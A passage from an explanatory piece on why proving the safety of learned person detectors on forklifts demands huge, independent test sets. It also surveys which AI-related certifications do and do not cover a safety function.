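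Failures per trial are easy to confuse with failures per hour. A truck that meets ten people an hour and misses one in 10,000 will miss someone every thousand hours on average, which is a thousand times too often for level d if every miss counts as a dangerous failure. To reach that level on its own, the network could miss only one person in ten million, and demonstrating that would take 30 million encounters.

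This makes the test of version 4.2 look weaker. The compiled network missed 38 of 4,000 kneeling or crouching people, or 0.95 per cent, against a limit of 1 per cent. But the tester can only say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1.2 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate was within the limit, the test could have included no more than 29 misses. Even if the network had detected all 12 people in matching vests, its true miss rate for that group could still have been as high as 22 per cent.

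All these figures assume that the trials are independent, which camera images seldom are. The 36 images of the crouching worker amount to little more than one trial, because a network that misses her in one will almost certainly miss her in the next. Suppose a manufacturer tests 30,000 images from about 830 such approaches. If the results within each approach have a correlation of 0.9, the images are worth roughly 920 independent trials. They support a claim of about one miss in 300, whereas 30,000 independent images would support a claim of one in 10,000.

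Other links between trials are harder to notice. The same twenty employees may appear in every scene, or all the recordings may come from July. When people start wearing winter coats, every truck in the fleet can start to miss them in the same week. Test conditions also have to match those in service, which differ between warehouses with and without a cold store. Staging rare cases gives better evidence about each one, but the manufacturer then has to estimate how often each occurs in service before it can calculate an overall rate.

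Retraining the network restarts the count of service hours. A fleet of 100 trucks collects about 42,000 hours a month, so a manufacturer that installs a new network every month can never use service data on the current version to claim a failure rate lower than one in 14,000 hours. Experience with earlier versions still provides some evidence, but the new network may miss people whom the old one detected.

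An independent monitor makes the amount of testing manageable. If the monitor already meets level d, the manufacturer can use a test of a few thousand encounters to show that the network rarely forces an emergency stop. It no longer has to show that the network almost never misses anyone.

### What existing approvals have rested on

Authorities have approved learned systems that can't fully explain their decisions, most clearly in medicine. Scientific American's *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer* mentions the first AI-aided diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The system works from photographs of the patient's eye, and the agency cleared it in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients. It detected more than mild disease in 87 per cent of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 91 per cent of the others.

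The evidence was measured performance on the intended task, as the medical side of the dispute recommends, but the system missed about one affected patient in eight. That miss rate can be acceptable when many patients would otherwise have had no examination and can return for another one. A forklift that fails to detect a person may hit them before it has another chance to detect them.

No industrial machine appears to have been publicly certified with a stop that depends only on a learned person detector. The certified functions that companies announce mostly rely on measured distance. Robotics 24/7's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies the Safety Features of Mobile Industrial Robots’ AMRs* reports that TÜV Rheinland approved 13 safety functions on two transport robots, which detect obstacles with laser scanners. Rocking Robots describes the MR-1, a fenceless industrial robot that its maker advertises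 as "Physical AI". Its safety features have performance level d, and it slows down when range sensors detect something nearby.

Companies that sell learned person detection for machines may present it as assistance. SICK's Visionary AI-Assist combines a stereo camera with software that classifies people, so a mobile machine can give selective warnings (All About Industries' *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution*). A failed warning is still a problem, but the machine relies on the driver or another safety function to stop it.

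Some certificates with "AI" in the title don't cover a safety function. In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle document on AI safety. It covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. The certification is useful evidence that the centre works in an orderly way, but it doesn't establish that a particular network detects pedestrians.

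According to Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*, TÜV SÜD offers a voluntary mark for low-risk AI, and its first uses include driverless transport vehicles in warehouses. A buyer who sees the mark on a forklift could easily assume that it covers the detection of people, so she should ask for the certificate and check which function, version and operating conditions it lists.

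TÜV AUSTRIA has a certification scheme for machine learning. It began with models trained on labelled examples, which it considered to have clearly defined problems and to allow formal interpretation and validation. A person detector is such a model, but its labels make the problem look more clearly defined than it is, because some cases, such as legs behind a pallet, are ambiguous.

Research groups are working on the safety approval that AI-based human detection still lacks. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype that uses a camera and AI, instead of measures such as light barriers, to detect people around collaborative robots. A project presented by the German university RPTU aims to combine learned human detection with a safety computer for humanoid robots. The researchers plan to develop the certification procedure and reusable parts of an assurance case along with the robot,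 because industry has no standard procedure for such machines yet.
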